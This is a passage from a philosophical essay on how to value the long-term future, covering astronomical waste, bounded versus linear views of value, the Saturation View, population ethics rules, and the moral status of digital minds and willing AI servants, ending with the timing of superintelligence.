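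On a linear view, value grows in proportion to the resources people use, so two galaxies are worth twice as much as one if people use both equally well. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that 20 billion galaxies are within reach. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would then achieve one twenty-billionth of the value of a best feasible future. A common-sense utopia around a single star would achieve about 10⁻²² of that value, far less than the 0.0001 that Moorhouse and MacAskill stipulate for it.

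These fractions hold only if the best feasible future fills the reachable universe. If it used only one galaxy in a hundred, the Milky Way society's share would rise to one in 200 million. If humanity had less than a one in ten thousand chance of ever leaving the Milky Way, the best feasible future would be one inside it, and the ideal Milky Way society might be close to the best. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think settling other star systems is feasible and even likely if humanity survives.

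### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gave an early estimate of how much goes unused. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. With very advanced technology, the energy of one star might power 10⁴² computer operations per second, and a human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ or fewer. One star could then power 10²⁵ simulated people at once, and the whole supercluster could power 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, we would lose about 10³⁸ possible lives for each century we delay settling the supercluster, or about 10²⁹ every second.

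Bostrom also gives an estimate for readers who doubt that a computer could support a person, which assumes ten billion biological humans around each star. The loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

He put avoiding extinction ahead of expanding quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the potential value, while extinction loses all of it. By his reckoning, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, later writers often use the phrase for the loss from failed or flawed expansion rather than from delay. In that sense, a humanity that never expanded would waste almost all of its potential value, even if everyone were content.

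Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on hedonism. Someone who values friendship, noble character or beauty can accept it, as long as they don't count a person's welfare for less because many others are happy or because it comes later. Many philosophers dispute the argument's assumption that new lives are good, but Bostrom points out that people already alive could also use astronomical resources, perhaps to extend their lives and expand their minds. He sees no clear reason why the benefits must fall off sharply. If he is right, a megawatt each might be too little even on a view that counts only existing people.

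### How well people use each galaxy

On a linear view, a future's value relative to the ideal use of all resources is the share of resources people use multiplied by how well they use them on average, where 1 is the best possible use. A near-best future needs both numbers to be at least 0.9, so using every galaxy is not enough. A civilisation that settles all 20 billion galaxies but gets 5% of the possible value from each would have a value of 0.05.

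Moorhouse and MacAskill think that ordinary good uses of resources would produce little value compared with the best use. On a linear view, each region adds its own value whatever happens elsewhere, so some arrangement of matter and energy yields the most value per unit, and the best outcome repeats it as often as possible. That arrangement might be a planet that flourishes for an epoch, or a short experience of bliss in a computer the size of a sugar cube. They expect value per unit of resource to have a fat-tailed distribution, meaning a few cases lie far above the rest, as with personal wealth or city sizes. People who simply live the lives they want would be unlikely to use resources in one of the most valuable ways.

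Moorhouse and MacAskill draw part of their evidence from extreme experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the bliss that came with his epilepsy. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both men exaggerated, but note that both had ordinary human brains and that other kinds of mind might feel far more.

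They also cite a survey in which over half the respondents called their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if intensity followed a Pareto distribution, the standard fat-tailed curve, these answers would imply that average intensity is infinite. No brain could produce that, so the respondents were probably exaggerating too, or intensity follows some other curve.

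Moorhouse and MacAskill add that uncertainty about the tail is enough to make ordinary use look far worse than the best. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the best use of a galaxy is 1,000 times as good as an ordinary one, and an 80% chance that it is only twice as good. The best use is then worth about 202 ordinary ones in expectation, so ordinary use achieves only about 0.5% of that value. But if we average the fractions instead, ordinary use achieves 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.001, or about 40% of the best. The first method gives a lower figure because it puts more weight on the possibility that the best use is 1,000 times as good.

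The charge of fanaticism, which led Moorhouse and MacAskill to consider a ceiling on value, is harder to dismiss at this scale. If common-sense utopia is worth 10⁻²² of the best feasible future, then a one in 10²⁰ chance of that best future, with extinction otherwise, has a hundred times the expected value of common-sense utopia.

### A ceiling on the value of the universe

A bounded view puts a ceiling on value. This seems to support the idea that satisfying present preferences is nearly enough, because a modest future might already be close to the ceiling, but that depends on what the ceiling applies to.

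Suppose the value of the whole universe has an upper limit. Let one unit be the most value humanity could create, and let a universe containing W units be worth W/(W + 0.01), which can never reach 1. If nobody else exists, humanity can use half of its resources and still get 99% of the value it could add. If another civilisation has already created one unit, using half gets 67%. If others have created a million units, it gets 50.00003%, almost exactly the 50% that a linear view would give. Humanity's contribution is then so small relative to the total that the curve is nearly straight over that range.

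*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) cites an estimate, with 99% confidence, that the universe is at least 7.7 times the size of the part we can observe, and its author knows of no cosmologist who has proposed an upper limit. In *A Map of the Universe*, Richard Gott and colleagues estimate that the observable part contains around 6 × 10²² stars, but that our radio signals will only ever pass about 2 × 10²¹ of them. On these estimates, humanity could reach at most about one in 30 of the observable stars, and a smaller share of all stars.

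Stars with nobody living around them add no value to the universe, so this argument depends on there being other civilisations. Moorhouse and MacAskill think there are very likely a vast number of them, because the universe is so big and may even be infinite. If they are wrong and humanity is alone, a ceiling on the universe's total value could make a modest future nearly as good as a vast one. Oddly, on this view, how bad it is to leave galaxies empty depends on whether there are aliens too far away for us ever to meet.

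### A ceiling on humanity's contribution

The ceiling could instead apply to the difference humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. If this ceiling is very high, value is still nearly linear on this view over anything humanity can do. If it is low enough to fit the intuition that common-sense utopia is wonderful, a small civilisation could get close to the ceiling.

These difference-making views have the strange consequence that a policy can rank higher even though it gives the universe worse prospects. Suppose the rest of the universe contains either 0 or 10 units of value, with equal probability. A cautious policy adds 1 unit in either case, so the universe ends up with 1 or 11. A reckless policy adds 11.1 units if the rest is empty and destroys 8.9 if it isn't, so the universe ends up with 11.1 or 1.1. The reckless policy gives the universe better prospects, because 11.1 and 1.1 are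 each slightly more than 11 and 1, and all four outcomes are equally likely under their policies. But if we score humanity's difference on a curve that flattens out in both directions, such as x/(x + 1) for a gain of x and −x/(x + 1) for a loss of x, the cautious policy scores 0.5 on average and the reckless one about 0.01.

Philosophers call this a violation of stochastic dominance, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. A defender might reply that people care about what they themselves bring about. That seems reasonable as a claim about people's motives, but it is harder to accept as an account of which universe is better.

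### Adding up goods and bads

Someone who accepts a low ceiling on humanity's contribution still has to decide how bads, such as lives of suffering, count against goods. Suppose x stars' worth of good lives scores f(x) = x/(x + 0.25), so that common-sense utopia around one star scores f(1) = 0.8. With separate aggregation, we apply the curve to the goods and to the bads and then subtract, giving f(goods) − f(bads). With joint aggregation, we subtract first and then apply the curve, giving f(goods − bads).

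With joint aggregation, a future with ten stars' worth of goods and one star's worth of bads scores 0.97, and a future with five stars' worth of goods and no bads scores 0.95. With separate aggregation, the first future scores only 0.18, while the second still scores 0.95.

Separate aggregation makes a large civilisation extremely sensitive to bads. Suppose people settle all 10²² stars and use one part in 10²² of the resources for bads and the rest for goods. The goods score almost exactly 1, but the bads amount to one star's worth and score 0.8, so the future is worth 0.2. It would be worth less than 0.5 for any f(1), the score for one star's worth, above 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this with a world of $400 trillion in wealth spending less than a ten-millionth of a cent on bad things, though $400 trillion divided by 10²² is about four millionths of a cent. For the future to be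 near-best, the bads would have to come to less than about a thirty-sixth of one star's worth.

If the badness of suffering has no upper limit and each further bad counts as much as the first one does on this curve, one star's worth of bads counts for −4. The civilisation of 10²² stars is then worth −3 overall, which is far worse than extinction.

But separate aggregation rates small futures higher than Moorhouse and MacAskill's verdict suggests. Common-sense utopia around one star, with 1% of its resources going to bads, still scores 0.76, much more than the civilisation that settled every star with almost no bads. Just over two stars' worth of goods, with no bads, would be enough for a near-best future. If people were content with what they have and nobody expanded, this view would support the claim that satisfying present preferences is close to enough, provided those people weren't keeping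 billions of animals in misery. Moorhouse and MacAskill still class the view as fussy, since a future in which civilisation spreads would have to contain almost no bads to be near-best.

Joint aggregation is easygoing even about large futures, because enough goods can make up for any quantity of bads. But it faces a problem that Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale-tipping. If a future contains a million galaxies of horrors and just enough galaxies of good lives to cancel them out, its value is 0, the same as extinction. Adding a common-sense utopia around one more star raises that value to 0.8, even though it changes less than one part in 10¹⁷ of what the future contains.

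Joint views also tend to favour extinction if there is no limit to how much bads can lower a future's value. Suppose the worst feasible future is worth −10,000 and the best is worth 1. A one in ten thousand chance of the worst would then cancel out a near-certainty of the best.

Another way to avoid scale-tipping is to multiply people's average welfare by a function of population size that rises more and more slowly. This is the simplest version of the variable-value view, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed. When the horrors and the good lives cancel out, average welfare is zero, and one more happy star barely changes it, so the future's value stays close to zero. But if the population includes distant aliens, the value of humanity's contribution becomes nearly linear again, so this view must also apply only to the difference humanity makes. And if very bad futures count in proportion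 to their size, as common sense suggests they should, a small risk of one can still make extinction look better than survival.

### The Saturation View

MacAskill and the philosopher Christian Tarsney have been developing a more elaborate bounded view, and Forethought published a draft as *The Saturation View* (2026). It starts from an objection to linear views that doesn't depend on gambles. If one kind of life yields the most welfare per unit of resource, the best future on a linear view consists of as many copies of that life as physics allows. *The Saturation View* calls this a monoculture and argues that a world of many different excellent lives would be better, even with slightly less total welfare.

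On the Saturation View, each experience or life has a place in a space of possible types, with similar types close together. Its welfare adds value at its own place and at places nearby, but the more welfare a place has accumulated, the less value further welfare adds there. The value of the world is the total value from good experiences minus the total disvalue from bad ones.

The draft illustrates this with a three-by-three grid. A life in an outer square spreads its welfare equally over that square and all the squares touching it, including diagonally. A square that receives x units of welfare has brightness x/(x + 1), and the world's value is the sum of the nine brightnesses, so it can never exceed 9. If 4,000 units of welfare all go to one type of life in a corner, four squares receive 1,000 units each, and the world is worth just under 4. If the four corner types get 1,000 units each,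 every square is nearly at full brightness, and the world is worth about 8.98.

The grid also shows how the view deals with fanaticism. Linear views lead to extreme gambles through a series of steps that each look reasonable. A 0.999 chance of ten times as much welfare, with nothing otherwise, seems better than what we have for certain, and the same goes for the next such trade. After 50,000 trades, we have a chance of about 2 × 10⁻²² of an enormous amount of welfare. On the grid, if we start with the varied world worth 8.975, the first trade is worthwhile because it has an expected value of 8.989. The second lowers the expected value to 8.982, so we should stop after the first. Further trades aren't worthwhile because almost all of the grid is already lit.

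The view avoids some of the problems of other bounded views. Aliens whose experiences are unlike ours contribute value separately from us, so their existence doesn't change how much our choices are worth. In the version Forethought prefers, value also rises almost in proportion to welfare until there are enormous numbers of near-copies, so the view gives roughly the same results as a linear one in ordinary cases.

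In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill says that if the saturation view is right, eutopia is a very narrow target. Even a future full of joyful and very different human lives could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value, because it might contain no alien or AI-like minds. That counts against relying on present preferences, because people now alive mostly want human lives for themselves and their children. If they could choose any life, they might also all choose much the same one, which would satisfy each of them but make the world dull.

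Elliott Thornley objects that moving from the monoculture to the varied world makes some people worse off and benefits nobody. MacAskill answers that few people would choose to relive their single best moment forever, and that variety could matter across lives as it does within one. This will not persuade someone who sees a deep difference between sacrificing one of your own moments and sacrificing another person's welfare.

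The draft calls its treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against its own view. If the badness of suffering also saturates, then in a world that already contains enough suffering, adding any amount of similar suffering can be worthwhile for the sake of one barely positive life. A reader of Forethought's newsletter adds that if both the bliss and the torment are already saturated, it could be good to move infinitely many people from the bliss to the torment so that someone can eat an M&M. The draft replies that any view with a floor on badness has similar consequences when we maximise expected value, and that without a floor, tiny risks of enormous suffering dominate every decision.

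In an infinite universe, every type of experience might already exist infinitely many times, in which case nothing we did could make the world better. The draft suggests using a number system with infinitely small quantities, so that another happy life adds some value, although less than any ordinary positive number. We could then say which of two futures is better, but the fraction of the best feasible value that a future achieves would no longer mean much.

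### Putting the views on one scale

Nobody can be sure which of these views is right, so one option is to average them. Moorhouse and MacAskill divide their confidence equally between a linear view with no limit on goods or bads, a view with limits on both, and a view with a limit only on goods.

| Outcome | No limits | Limits on goods and bads | Limit on goods only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
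| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Common-sense utopia again averages about 0.53, although the essay converts this to a 54% chance of the best feasible future. Even with this favorable method it isn't near-best, and no division of confidence among the three views would make it near-best, because its value is at most 0.8 on each of them. It remains mostly great as long as the view without limits receives no more than about 37% of the confidence.

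Moorhouse and MacAskill reject that average because it treats the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future as equal on every view. We could instead assume that the views agree on the difference between the worst future and the best, or between the worst future and extinction.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also try comparing the views in pairs. The view with no limits and the view that limits only goods both count bads in proportion, so they presumably agree about how bad the worst future is. To make them agree, the column for the view with no limits must be multiplied by 10,000. The two views that limit goods seem to agree about good futures, so their columns stay the same. The best feasible future is then worth 10,000 on the view with no limits and 1 on each of the others.

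The scale also affects which risks are worth taking. Suppose a safe plan has a 5% chance of the best feasible future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious plan has a 70% chance of the best, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst. Working through the stipulated numbers gives these results, as fractions of the average value of the best feasible future:

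| What the views agree about | Common-sense utopia | Safe plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from extinction to best | 0.53 | 0.53 | −333 |
| Distance from worst to best | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Distance from worst to extinction | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Comparison in pairs | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Common-sense utopia goes from mostly great to nearly worthless, and the ambitious plan goes from a catastrophe to the better choice by a factor of ten, although what the individual views imply hasn't changed. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more plausible to equalise the variance in the value that each view assigns to outcomes. With their assumptions, the safe plan then comes out slightly ahead.

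They think that the two most plausible methods for comparing the views, variance and comparison in pairs, both imply that more is at stake on the view that value has no limit, when every option is better than extinction. If so, even someone who gives that view only a one-third chance of being right should care a lot about unused galaxies. But they also mention an argument for giving it less influence. Before knowing what the universe was like, its supporters would want influence mainly in universes where far more value is possible than here, and would give up influence in a universe like ours to get it. On that approach, the two views that set a limit would decide most questions in our universe, and common-sense utopia would score close to 0.8.

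## Creating new people and digital minds

An empty galaxy is a loss only if it matters that people could have lived there but don't. Those people don't exist, so they have no preferences to satisfy.

If we judge a future by whether everyone alive today gets what they want, a possible person matters only through the wishes of people alive today. If a couple want a daughter, having her counts much as getting a house they wanted would. Her own enjoyment of life adds nothing unless someone alive today wants her to enjoy it. Creating ten billion people whom nobody alive today wishes for would add nothing, however good their lives would be.

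Many people alive today hope for grandchildren, and many would be sorry to think of humanity dying out. But a few grandchildren each would add only billions of lives, while the stars within reach could support vastly more. As Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, a larger society need not make anyone already in it better off, so most people might never want their society to grow.

### Ten billion contented lives

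Suppose eight billion people each have a wellbeing of 80, on a scale where 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. We could add ten billion people with contented lives at 50. Nobody now alive would gain or lose, and nobody has a preference about it. Five rules from population ethics differ on whether adding them would make the outcome better.

| Rule | What it counts | Verdict on adding the ten billion |
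|---|---|---|
| Prior existence | Only beings who exist already or will exist whatever we decide | Makes no difference |
| Neutrality | Everyone, except that a good new life is no reason to create it | Neither better nor worse |
| Antifrustrationism | Frustrated wants as bad, and satisfied wants as no better than having no wants | Worse, because contented people still have some frustrated wants |
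| Total view | Everyone's wellbeing, added up | Better, by 500 billion |
| Critical level | Wellbeing above a fixed positive level, minus any shortfall below it | Better if the level is under 50, worse if it is over 50 |

In *Practical Ethics* (1979), Peter Singer set out the prior-existence rule and the total view as two ways for a utilitarian to treat beings who don't exist yet. The prior-existence rule is the closest of the five to a standard based on present people's wants. Its worst consequence, which Singer recognized, is that it ignores the misery of the people we would create just as it ignores their contentment. The rule would give us no reason not to create ten billion people in constant agony, because none of them would exist otherwise.

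*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) raises another difficulty for counting only existing people. Climate policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so what we do now will determine which individuals are alive in 2200. Almost none of them would have existed under a different policy, so a strict version of the rule gives no moral reason to protect them from a hotter world. If protecting them is expensive, the rule may even give a reason not to. A standard based on present preferences does a little better, because many people now alive want their descendants to have a bearable climate.

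Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Most philosophers who agree with him still think it wrong to create someone whose life will be miserable. Together, these two judgements are called the procreation asymmetry. Parfit's *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* examines one reason for neutrality about making happy people, a principle on which extra people could not make an outcome better in itself because their existence would not be better for anyone.

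The asymmetry counts against large populations. If one newcomer in a million is miserable, adding ten billion people creates 10,000 miserable lives, and the contentment of the others does not offset them. Adding nobody is then better, and the same reasoning applies to every later generation. Shulman and Bostrom mention versions that avoid this by letting good lives offset bad ones. In these versions, a future's overall value must be above zero, but going further above zero does not make the future better.

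### How neutrality absorbs other goods

John Broome, in *Weighing Lives* (2004), argued that neutrality has a worse problem, which arises even if no life is miserable. Adding ten billion people at 50 can't be *exactly as good* as adding nobody. If it were, adding the same people at 30 would be too, and the two additions would then be equally good, although 50 is plainly better for the people concerned. So neutrality must mean that adding them is neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. Broome then compares worlds like these:

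| World | Eight billion present people | Ten billion new people |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody new | 80 each | None |
| Contented newcomers | 80 each | 50 each |
| Richer incumbents | 90 each | 30 each |

"Richer incumbents" looks better than "Nobody new", because every present person gains 10 and adding newcomers whose lives are worth living is supposed to be neutral. But "Contented newcomers" is better than "Richer incumbents", since both contain the same people and the newcomers lose 200 billion in "Richer incumbents" while the incumbents gain only 80 billion. If "Richer incumbents" were better than "Nobody new", then "Contented newcomers" would be too, which neutrality rules out. So "Richer incumbents" can't be better than "Nobody new". Adding supposedly neutral people has cancelled a large benefit to everyone now alive, and it can cancel harms in the same way.

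Johann Frick's theory of conditional reasons offers a way to avoid this problem. He compares making people's lives go well to keeping promises. If you make a promise, you have a reason to keep it, but you have no reason to make promises just to keep them. You also have a reason not to make a promise you know you would break. Similarly, he argues, we have no reason to create people in order to make them happy, but we do have a reason not to create people whose lives will be wretched. The forum post *Conditional interests asymmetries and EA priorities* applies Frick's idea to interests in general.

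On this approach, if the only options are "Nobody new" and "Richer incumbents", we may choose "Richer incumbents" and count the gain to present people in full. If "Contented newcomers" is also available, "Richer incumbents" is wrong because it needlessly leaves the newcomers at 30. *Modal Ethics* (2018) similarly holds that adding new people need not make the world better, but that if we create them, we shouldn't leave them worse off when we could do better by them without unduly burdening others.

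The drawback is that whether an option is acceptable can depend on what else we could have done. The gamble method doesn't allow for this because it gives each future one fixed value. It also doesn't allow for Broome's version of neutrality, in which some futures can't be compared. A defender of neutrality may therefore have to say that "90% of the best" has no clear meaning when two futures contain different people.

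### A satisfied want and no want

One way to restore a fixed ranking is to hold that if an option is wrong in a choice among three, it is worse than the permissible options in every choice. Suppose a want could be fully satisfied, partly satisfied or never exist. Satisfying it only partly is then wrong, and the other two options are permissible. If that ranking holds in every choice, a partly satisfied want is worse than no want, even when nobody could have satisfied it fully.

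In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) defends a view of this kind called antifrustrationism, which says that having a satisfied preference and having no preference are equally good, other things being equal. It easily explains Parfit's addict case, since creating a craving and then satisfying it achieves nothing. But almost everyone has some frustrated preferences, so it implies that a thousand years of joy with one tedious hour would be worse than never having lived, and that a universe in which nobody ever lived would be at least as good as any other.

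Antifrustrationism is also the rule most favourable to the idea that satisfying present preferences is enough. It implies that no outcome could be better than one in which everyone alive gets everything they want and nobody else comes into existence. But it also implies that removing the composer's ambition is as good as fulfilling it, and that once today's people are gone, no future is better than extinction.

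### Adding up wellbeing

On the total view, the eight billion people now alive have 640 billion units of wellbeing, and the ten billion would add 500 billion. Satisfying everyone now alive and adding nobody would therefore achieve 56% of the wellbeing available in this one choice.

The worst consequence of the total view is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. On this view, a population of 120 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 0.01 units each, is better than the eighteen billion people in the example, because its total is 1,200 billion units rather than 1,140 billion. Present people also have no special claim under the total view. If the resources that sustain them would produce more wellbeing in someone else, the view implies that those resources should be transferred.

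Critical-level views avoid the repugnant conclusion by measuring each life's wellbeing from a certain level above zero, so adding lives at 0.01 no longer makes the outcome better. If the level is 20, the ten billion contented lives add 300 billion. If it is 60, they subtract 100 billion, even though each life is good for the person living it. Adding one billion people in misery at −30 would then subtract only 90 billion, so creating them would be better than creating the ten billion contented people. With a lower level, the same problem arises for less contented lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that on a critical-level view, a future of happy but very short-lived beings, such as digital ones run for a single task, could have negative value.

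Broome ends up with a view of this type, and it isn't obvious that anyone can do better. Each of the five rules has a consequence that most people find very hard to accept. Under the present-preference standard, the ten billion would be no gain. Only the prior-existence rule and neutrality give the same result, and under antifrustrationism the ten billion would be a loss.

### Whether digital minds would matter

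Many of the new beings that a very advanced society could create might be digital minds rather than humans. Digital minds are AI systems or simulated brains with experiences or interests of their own.

A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, as people do. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, doubts that present AI systems have moral status but thinks we should take seriously the possibility that later ones will. Philosophers often hold that consciousness is enough for moral status, and several prominent theories tie consciousness to ways of processing information that a computer might share. Experts disagree about whether AI could be conscious, and some philosophers, including John Searle, are sceptical.

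Some objections concern where a being came from. The philosopher Steve Torrance suggests that only organic creatures can matter morally, partly because an artificial being gets its purposes from its makers. Steve Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, replies that Labradors really do want to fetch, even though breeders gave them that desire, and that we would matter no less if God had designed us.

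Shulman and Bostrom hold that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if they are made of different materials. That seems right, but it doesn't settle which machines have conscious experience.

The present-preference standard gives no direct weight to the welfare of newly created minds. If people want software that does their accounts, and the software turns out to be conscious and miserable, the standard is still fully met unless somebody objects to its suffering.

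### Getting more wellbeing from the same resources

Shulman and Bostrom use the word "super-beneficiary" for a being that is far better than any human at turning resources into wellbeing. They describe several ways to make one. Digital minds might need far fewer resources to stay alive. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life. Faster hardware could also let a mind think thousands of times faster than we do. The extra speed takes more hardware, so it doesn't save resources in the same way, but one such mind could keep benefiting from wealth long after a human had run out of ways to spend it.

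Designers could also change what minds feel. Evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters as much. A designed mind could have pleasures as strong as our worst pains, without the boredom that reduces human enjoyment.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* suggests several ways digital minds could benefit more than humans do, one of which is copying themselves quickly. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that this confuses a being who benefits more than a human does with a crowd that benefits more in total. The difference matters because, if adding good lives is neutral, the prospect of a crowd gives us no reason to create it. The other ways may be open to existing people, some of whom might choose to become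 digital, so they matter even on a view that counts only people already alive.

### Minds with easy wants

On the preference account of wellbeing, designers have the simpler option of building minds that are easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom's examples are minds whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist, or that somebody presses a particular red button once. Giving such minds everything they want would take almost no resources.

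Suppose eight billion people have 60% of what they want, and someone creates 72 billion easily pleased minds that have everything they want. Average satisfaction rises to 96%, but no human is better off. This is a good argument for restricting the standard to people who already exist. If it covered everyone who ever lives, a future could score higher just because someone created many minds that are easy to satisfy.

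Defenders of the preference account can try to exclude such wants. Some require a want to be reasonable, to come with feelings such as joy and disappointment, or to be one the person endorses on reflection. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could meet most of these conditions, because designers could give them human-like wishes for love, knowledge and achievement and satisfy those wishes in virtual reality. *Trivially Satisfied Desires* (Hemmerich 2023) treats such desires as a general problem for theories that equate wellbeing with getting what one wants. Antifrustrationism avoids this problem because it gives the fourteen-star minds no value.

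Building minds with extremely *strong* preferences is harder, because the unit on von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility scale is arbitrary. Multiplying all of one mind's utilities by a thousand would not change its choices, so comparing the strength of different minds' preferences requires a further rule. A rule that gives every mind equal weight would count a digital thermostat as much as a person.

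### Willing servants

Future designers might also create minds that want to serve humans, which Petersen defends. He imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that can make an artificial person with any built-in desires. The first button makes someone just like an ordinary child, and he thinks pressing it is no worse than using existing fertility treatments. The next button adds a strong love of sculpture or mathematics, and another makes a person who enjoys nothing more than helping others. It is then a small step to someone who gets the same thrill from freshly folded laundry that we get from a good meal.

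Petersen's main argument concerns autonomy. Evolution might one day produce humans who love mathematics far more than we do, and nobody would call them less free. The hypothetical Person-o-Matic could make an exact duplicate of one of them. Petersen finds it hard to believe that the evolved person would be free and the duplicate would not, when they differ only in how they came to exist. Both can reflect on their desires and resist them, as Gandhi resisted hunger.

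Bales thinks a person's autonomy depends partly on how other people have treated them. He uses a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele in which a dean hypnotises the easygoing Beth until she is as industrious as Ann. The two now have much the same psychology, but only Ann's desires developed in her own way. Bales thinks that someone who designs a person around their own wishes has also treated that person as a tool.

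Bales argues against the most favourable case of willing servitude he can construct. The servants are about as intelligent as humans, enjoy their work, do nothing immoral and could leave at any time. They have wanted to serve since they came into existence, and want nothing else. Bales objects that all their aims come from somebody else. For example, they want to vacuum only because a human wants a clean room. He compares them with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who chooses clothes, guests and everything else to suit her husband, though unlike the servants she probably keeps a few wishes of her own. He concludes that the servants lack the self-respect that autonomy requires.

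A defender might reply that these servants would otherwise not exist, so creating them doesn't harm them. Bales answers that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off. It may be wrong for a husband to change his wife's restaurant order while she is away from the table, even if the new meal is no worse for her. And it would be wrong for a couple to have a child solely to sell it into slavery, even if the child's life were worth living.

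Petersen and Bales disagree less than they seem to, because Petersen's artificial people can reconsider their desires, while Bales's servants never will. Bales accepts that making an AI serve people to some extent need not impair its autonomy if it has a wide range of other desires and can change them. But his argument depends on disputed theories of autonomy, and he worries that he may be projecting human needs onto very different beings. Chomanski thinks building such servants may well be immoral, but it shouldn't be a crime except perhaps in extreme cases.

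If Bales is roughly right, a world can contain a serious wrong even if everyone in it, including the servants, gets what they want. We could be strongly tempted to create such a world, because an AI that wants only what we want is less likely to turn against us. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be very hard to keep ourselves safe from them without mistreating them.

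### Judging AI by the interests of people now alive

Someone might accept all this and still think that our decisions should be based on the interests of existing people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this view to the decision to build AI far more capable than humans. He assumes that people now alive have about 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it would kill everyone with probability *x*, launching now raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* is below about 97%.

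The result depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If success gave them only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom also considers that people may value extra years less the more they already have, since few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them. If he models this with a curve from health economics and doesn't discount later years, the limit falls only to about 93%.

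These limits compare launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for a delay in which safety research reduces the risk, the best delay is usually some years at most. In his more detailed models, it is often best to reach the capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years, because safety research goes fastest once there is a real system to study.

Existing people's interests favour short delays. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.76% of everyone alive. If a successful launch would have saved them, a year's delay is worthwhile for existing people only if it reduces the risk of extinction by roughly 0.76 percentage points. In a 2003 paper that also counted possible future people, Bostrom estimated that reducing the risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years.

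In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls it abhorrent to argue for faster AI development in present circumstances. Another critic, in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, says the paper's calculation assumes away almost all the moral problems. Bostrom replies that he doesn't claim counting only existing people is the correct stance, and that it may be one component of a more plausible view.

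Maximizing present people's life expectancy is also different from satisfying their present preferences. Bostrom notes that an old woman might want a later launch for her grandchild's sake, and that people may care about generations who don't exist yet. Suppose someone cares equally about living a long life and about humanity surviving, and would live 40 more years without superintelligence or 1,400 with it. If humanity would survive without superintelligence, not launching gives them 0.5 × 40/1,400 + 0.5, or about 0.51 of what they want, so they should accept a risk of at most 49% from launching. Leaving out such wishes to simplify the arithmetic would misrepresent what most people want.

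### If only existing people count

If only existing people count, leaving the galaxies empty is a loss only to those who wanted them settled. This makes it much more plausible that satisfying present preferences would make a near-best future. It still isn't certain, because a person content to die at 90 might have enjoyed another thousand years.

The restriction is hard to maintain, however, because the set of existing people keeps changing. A child born next year will have wants and interests as real as ours, and so might a digital mind. Shulman and Bostrom point out that once super-beneficiaries exist, we can no longer ignore them on the grounds that they are merely possible. If they all had equal claims to a basic income, they could exhaust the budget, and if they could vote, they might outvote everyone else. This gives existing people a reason not to create them, or to create them with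 a built-in willingness to respect human privileges. Shulman and Bostrom wonder whether the second option would wrong them, as parents might wrong their children by engineering them to be obedient.

They suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. On the total view, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. For ordinary human purposes, it might be more than 90% as desirable as keeping everything, since 0.01% of the 10²² stars within reach would give each person now alive more than a hundred million stars. Giving today's people what they want would take at most that 0.01%, so on the total view almost all of the future's value depends on what happens to the other 99.99%.

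## Goods that satisfied people may not miss

Even if everyone who will ever live gets what they want, their world could still lack something valuable. People often find out what is wrong with their lives by becoming dissatisfied. Someone who thinks a garden would make life almost perfect gets one, grows used to it, and starts to mind the commute. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that if we reached a society that now seems near-best, we would likewise soon see how much better it could be. But they add that this comparison may mislead, because some losses would not make anyone dissatisfied.

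### Wrongs that nobody recognises

Evan Williams argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that Western societies are probably committing some terrible wrong without knowing it. He counts a wrong as a moral catastrophe if it is serious (closer to death or slavery than to an insult), it happens on a large scale, and many people are responsible for it.

He first argues that almost every past society had such a blind spot, so it would be surprising if our generation were the first to get everything right. The Romans, for example, thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people.

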